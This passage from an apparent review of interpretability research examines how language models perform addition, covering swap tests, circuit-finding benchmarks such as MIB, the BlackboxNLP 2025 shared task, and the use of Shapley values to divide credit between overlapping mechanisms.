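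Removing both directions reduced the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of directions left it at 99.12% on average. The researchers acknowledge that the model might have compensated for the loss, but the result gives little reason to think the model normally uses this carry. There is better evidence that it uses the intermediate sum, since most correct additions depend on the 28 neurons that write to that sum.

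Sutter, Yao and colleagues also describe a check that does not require removing anything. They moved the model's activity to many points in the plane formed by the two directions and recorded how the answer changed at each point. With ordinary subject-verb agreement, prompts with singular subjects already lay in the region that produces a singular verb, and prompts with plural subjects lay in the region that produces a plural one. With the false carry, both kinds of prompt lay in a region where the answer stayed the same, and only moves beyond that region changed it. An intervention can therefore control the output through values that the model never reaches on those prompts.

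### Different algorithms for different inputs

A partly successful swap test is hard to interpret. If 70% of swaps give the predicted answer, the algorithm might describe every input roughly, so that any swap has a 70% chance of working. Or it might describe 84% of the inputs perfectly and the rest not at all. If a swap works only when both inputs are in that 84%, the success rate is 0.84 × 0.84, or about 70%. The mechanism would be major in the second case, but only for an identifiable set of inputs.

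Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, try to separate these cases by assigning different algorithms to different inputs. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10 and looked for several possible intermediate values at each layer. They could swap each of the three numbers separately up to layer 4, but only the total by layer 11. In the layers between, the sum of the first two numbers did better than any other pair's sum, but no partial sum passed every test.

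For a middle layer, their method tests swaps between all pairs of the 1,000 possible problems. It then assigns each candidate algorithm the largest group of problems it can find on which swaps reach a required accuracy. Problems that fit none of the candidates go to a trivial algorithm, which specifies only that the network computes the total somehow. The trivial algorithm always passes but explains nothing, so the researchers measure the strength of an explanation by the share of inputs that the other algorithms cover.

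An algorithm covers fewer inputs when more of the swaps must succeed. The researchers also trained GPT-2 small on logical expressions with 64 possible inputs. When they required every swap to succeed, one combination of two algorithms covered 88% of the inputs, while neither algorithm covered half on its own. When they required only 80% of swaps to succeed, each algorithm covered every input by itself. A claim that a model "uses" an algorithm should therefore include both the share of inputs the algorithm covers and the share of swaps that succeed on them.

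The method chooses the groups after seeing which swaps work, so high coverage doesn't show that anyone could have predicted which algorithm a problem would follow. A rule stated in advance, such as one procedure for small numbers and another for large ones, would be more convincing. The method also assigns each input to a single algorithm, so it can't describe a prediction that two mechanisms contribute to at once, as the waves for rough size and exact digits do in GPT-2-XL.

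A model may also use different circuits for different inputs in less artificial settings. Franco and colleagues (2026), cited by Bayat Makou and colleagues, traced a separate circuit for each prompt in the name task and found that the circuits formed recurring families. An average over all prompts could hide a mechanism that is major in one family and absent from another.

### What circuit benchmarks show

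The other half of *MIB* compares methods for finding circuits. It tests each method on circuits of many sizes, so doing well at one convenient size isn't enough. It uses separate scores for two goals that earlier faithfulness scores often mixed together. The first score is the circuits' average faithfulness, where higher is better, and the second is the average distance between their faithfulness and 1, where 0 is best.

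The two scores differ when a circuit favours the correct answer more strongly than the full model does. If a circuit leaves out the parts that oppose the correct answer, its faithfulness might be 1.5. This improves the first score but worsens the second, because a complete account of the model has to include those parts. The second score is therefore better for ranking mechanisms. Some circuits overshoot by a lot. In the 2025 competition based on the benchmark, the best first score for GPT-2 on the name task was 2.43.

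For arithmetic in Llama-3.1 8B, the best methods found circuits whose average distance from the full model rounded to 0.00, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. But the search for a carry in the same model largely failed. Researchers can locate the connections that matter for addition much more reliably than they can say what those connections compute, and the choice between rules and rotation depends on what they compute.

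Testing connections one at a time can also give the wrong circuit. Mueller and colleagues trained a small model to contain a known circuit for the name task and measured how well each method ranked the circuit's connections above the others. A perfect ranking scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.5. The best method scored 0.81, but exactly patching every connection scored only 0.28. The researchers may have used too few examples for this slow method. They also note that the effects of removing connections separately may not predict the effect of removing several together.

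*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports no clear winner in the competition, because the best method depended on the score. One team resampled the prompts and discarded connections whose estimated effect changed sign between samples. This produced some of the circuits closest to the full model, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama the distance was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for an existing method. Another team did best on the first score by averaging the results of several methods.

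None of the entries improved on 65% accuracy for the carry. New mappings with a non-linear step raised accuracy on other variables, such as the continent of a city. Arad and colleagues warn that such mappings may find variables that the model doesn't contain, so the higher scores may not be progress.

Published circuits also do poorly under stricter statistical tests. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite earlier studies which found that many circuits fail tests of whether they are both sufficient and necessary for the behaviour, and that the circuit for the name task can fail systematically on harmless variations of the prompt. They also cite Méloux and colleagues, who found that gradient-based estimates of a component's importance vary widely between inputs. A ranking from one set of prompts should therefore include a margin of error, estimated by resampling the prompts.

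### Dividing the credit

When mechanisms overlap, even perfect measurements don't determine a unique share for each one. Suppose mechanisms A and B both favour the correct answer, and researchers measure how far that answer leads its strongest rival under four conditions. The numbers are invented.

| Mechanisms running | Lead of the correct answer |
|---|---|
| A and B | 4 |
| A alone | 4 |
| B alone | 3 |
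| Neither | 0 |

Removing A from the intact model reduces the correct answer's lead by 1, and removing B reduces it by 0. These figures measure what the model would lose if one mechanism stopped working. They add up to 1, although the two mechanisms together produce a lead of 4. If we count only correct answers, removing either mechanism alone has no effect, because the other keeps the correct answer ahead.

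Shapley values divide the whole lead between the mechanisms by averaging each one's contribution over the two orders in which they could be added. A raises the lead by 4 if it comes first and by 1 if it comes after B, so its value is 2.5. B raises it by 3 if it comes first and by 0 if it comes after A, so its value is 1.5, and the two values add up to 4. This is a way to share the credit if neither mechanism has priority over the other.

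Neither set of figures shows how much A and B each contribute when the model runs normally. B might be a backup that is inactive while A is working, in which case A directly supplies all 4. Or B might always add 3, while A adds 1 when B is running and 4 when it isn't. B would then supply most of the lead. Both possibilities fit the four measurements exactly, so researchers also have to measure the direct effects in the intact model to distinguish them.

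Shapley values also depend on how researchers divide the model. Suppose A consists of two parts that have no effect unless both are present. If we treat these parts as separate mechanisms, each gets a value of 1, and B's value rises from 1.5 to 2. The combined value of A's parts now only equals B's, although the model hasn't changed. This matters for addition, which one account describes as thousands of separate rules and the other as a single procedure.

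Researchers who call a mechanism major should state which question they are answering. The drop in performance after removing the mechanism is appropriate for predicting what an edit to the model would do, and the mechanism's direct effect on the output is appropriate for explaining an ordinary prediction. Shapley values are useful for dividing the total contribution among overlapping mechanisms, as long as the researchers state how they separated the mechanisms.

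### What is missing for addition

The published studies of addition in language models complete parts of this procedure, but not on the same model and the same problems.

| Requirement | Missing measurement |
|---|---|
| Same inputs and measure | Both mechanisms tested on one set of additions, including the model's mistakes |
| Separate parts | The overlap between the two teams' sets of important neurons in GPT-J |
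| Simulation | Fitted waves in place of neurons' responses as well as their inputs, and rule neurons that follow their rules exactly |
| Alone, removed and together | The lead with both mechanisms, with each alone, and with neither |
| Natural strength | Llama's circles turned at normal size, with a count of how many answers change as predicted |

Measuring the overlap between the two sets of neurons in GPT-J is the best first test, because the result determines which other measurements are possible. If the sets are largely separate, researchers can run each set without the other and measure all four leads. If they are largely the same, neither mechanism can have a separate share. Researchers would then have to compare the two descriptions by how well each predicts the model's answers on new problems and after new interventions, and by how many adjustable parameters each description needs.
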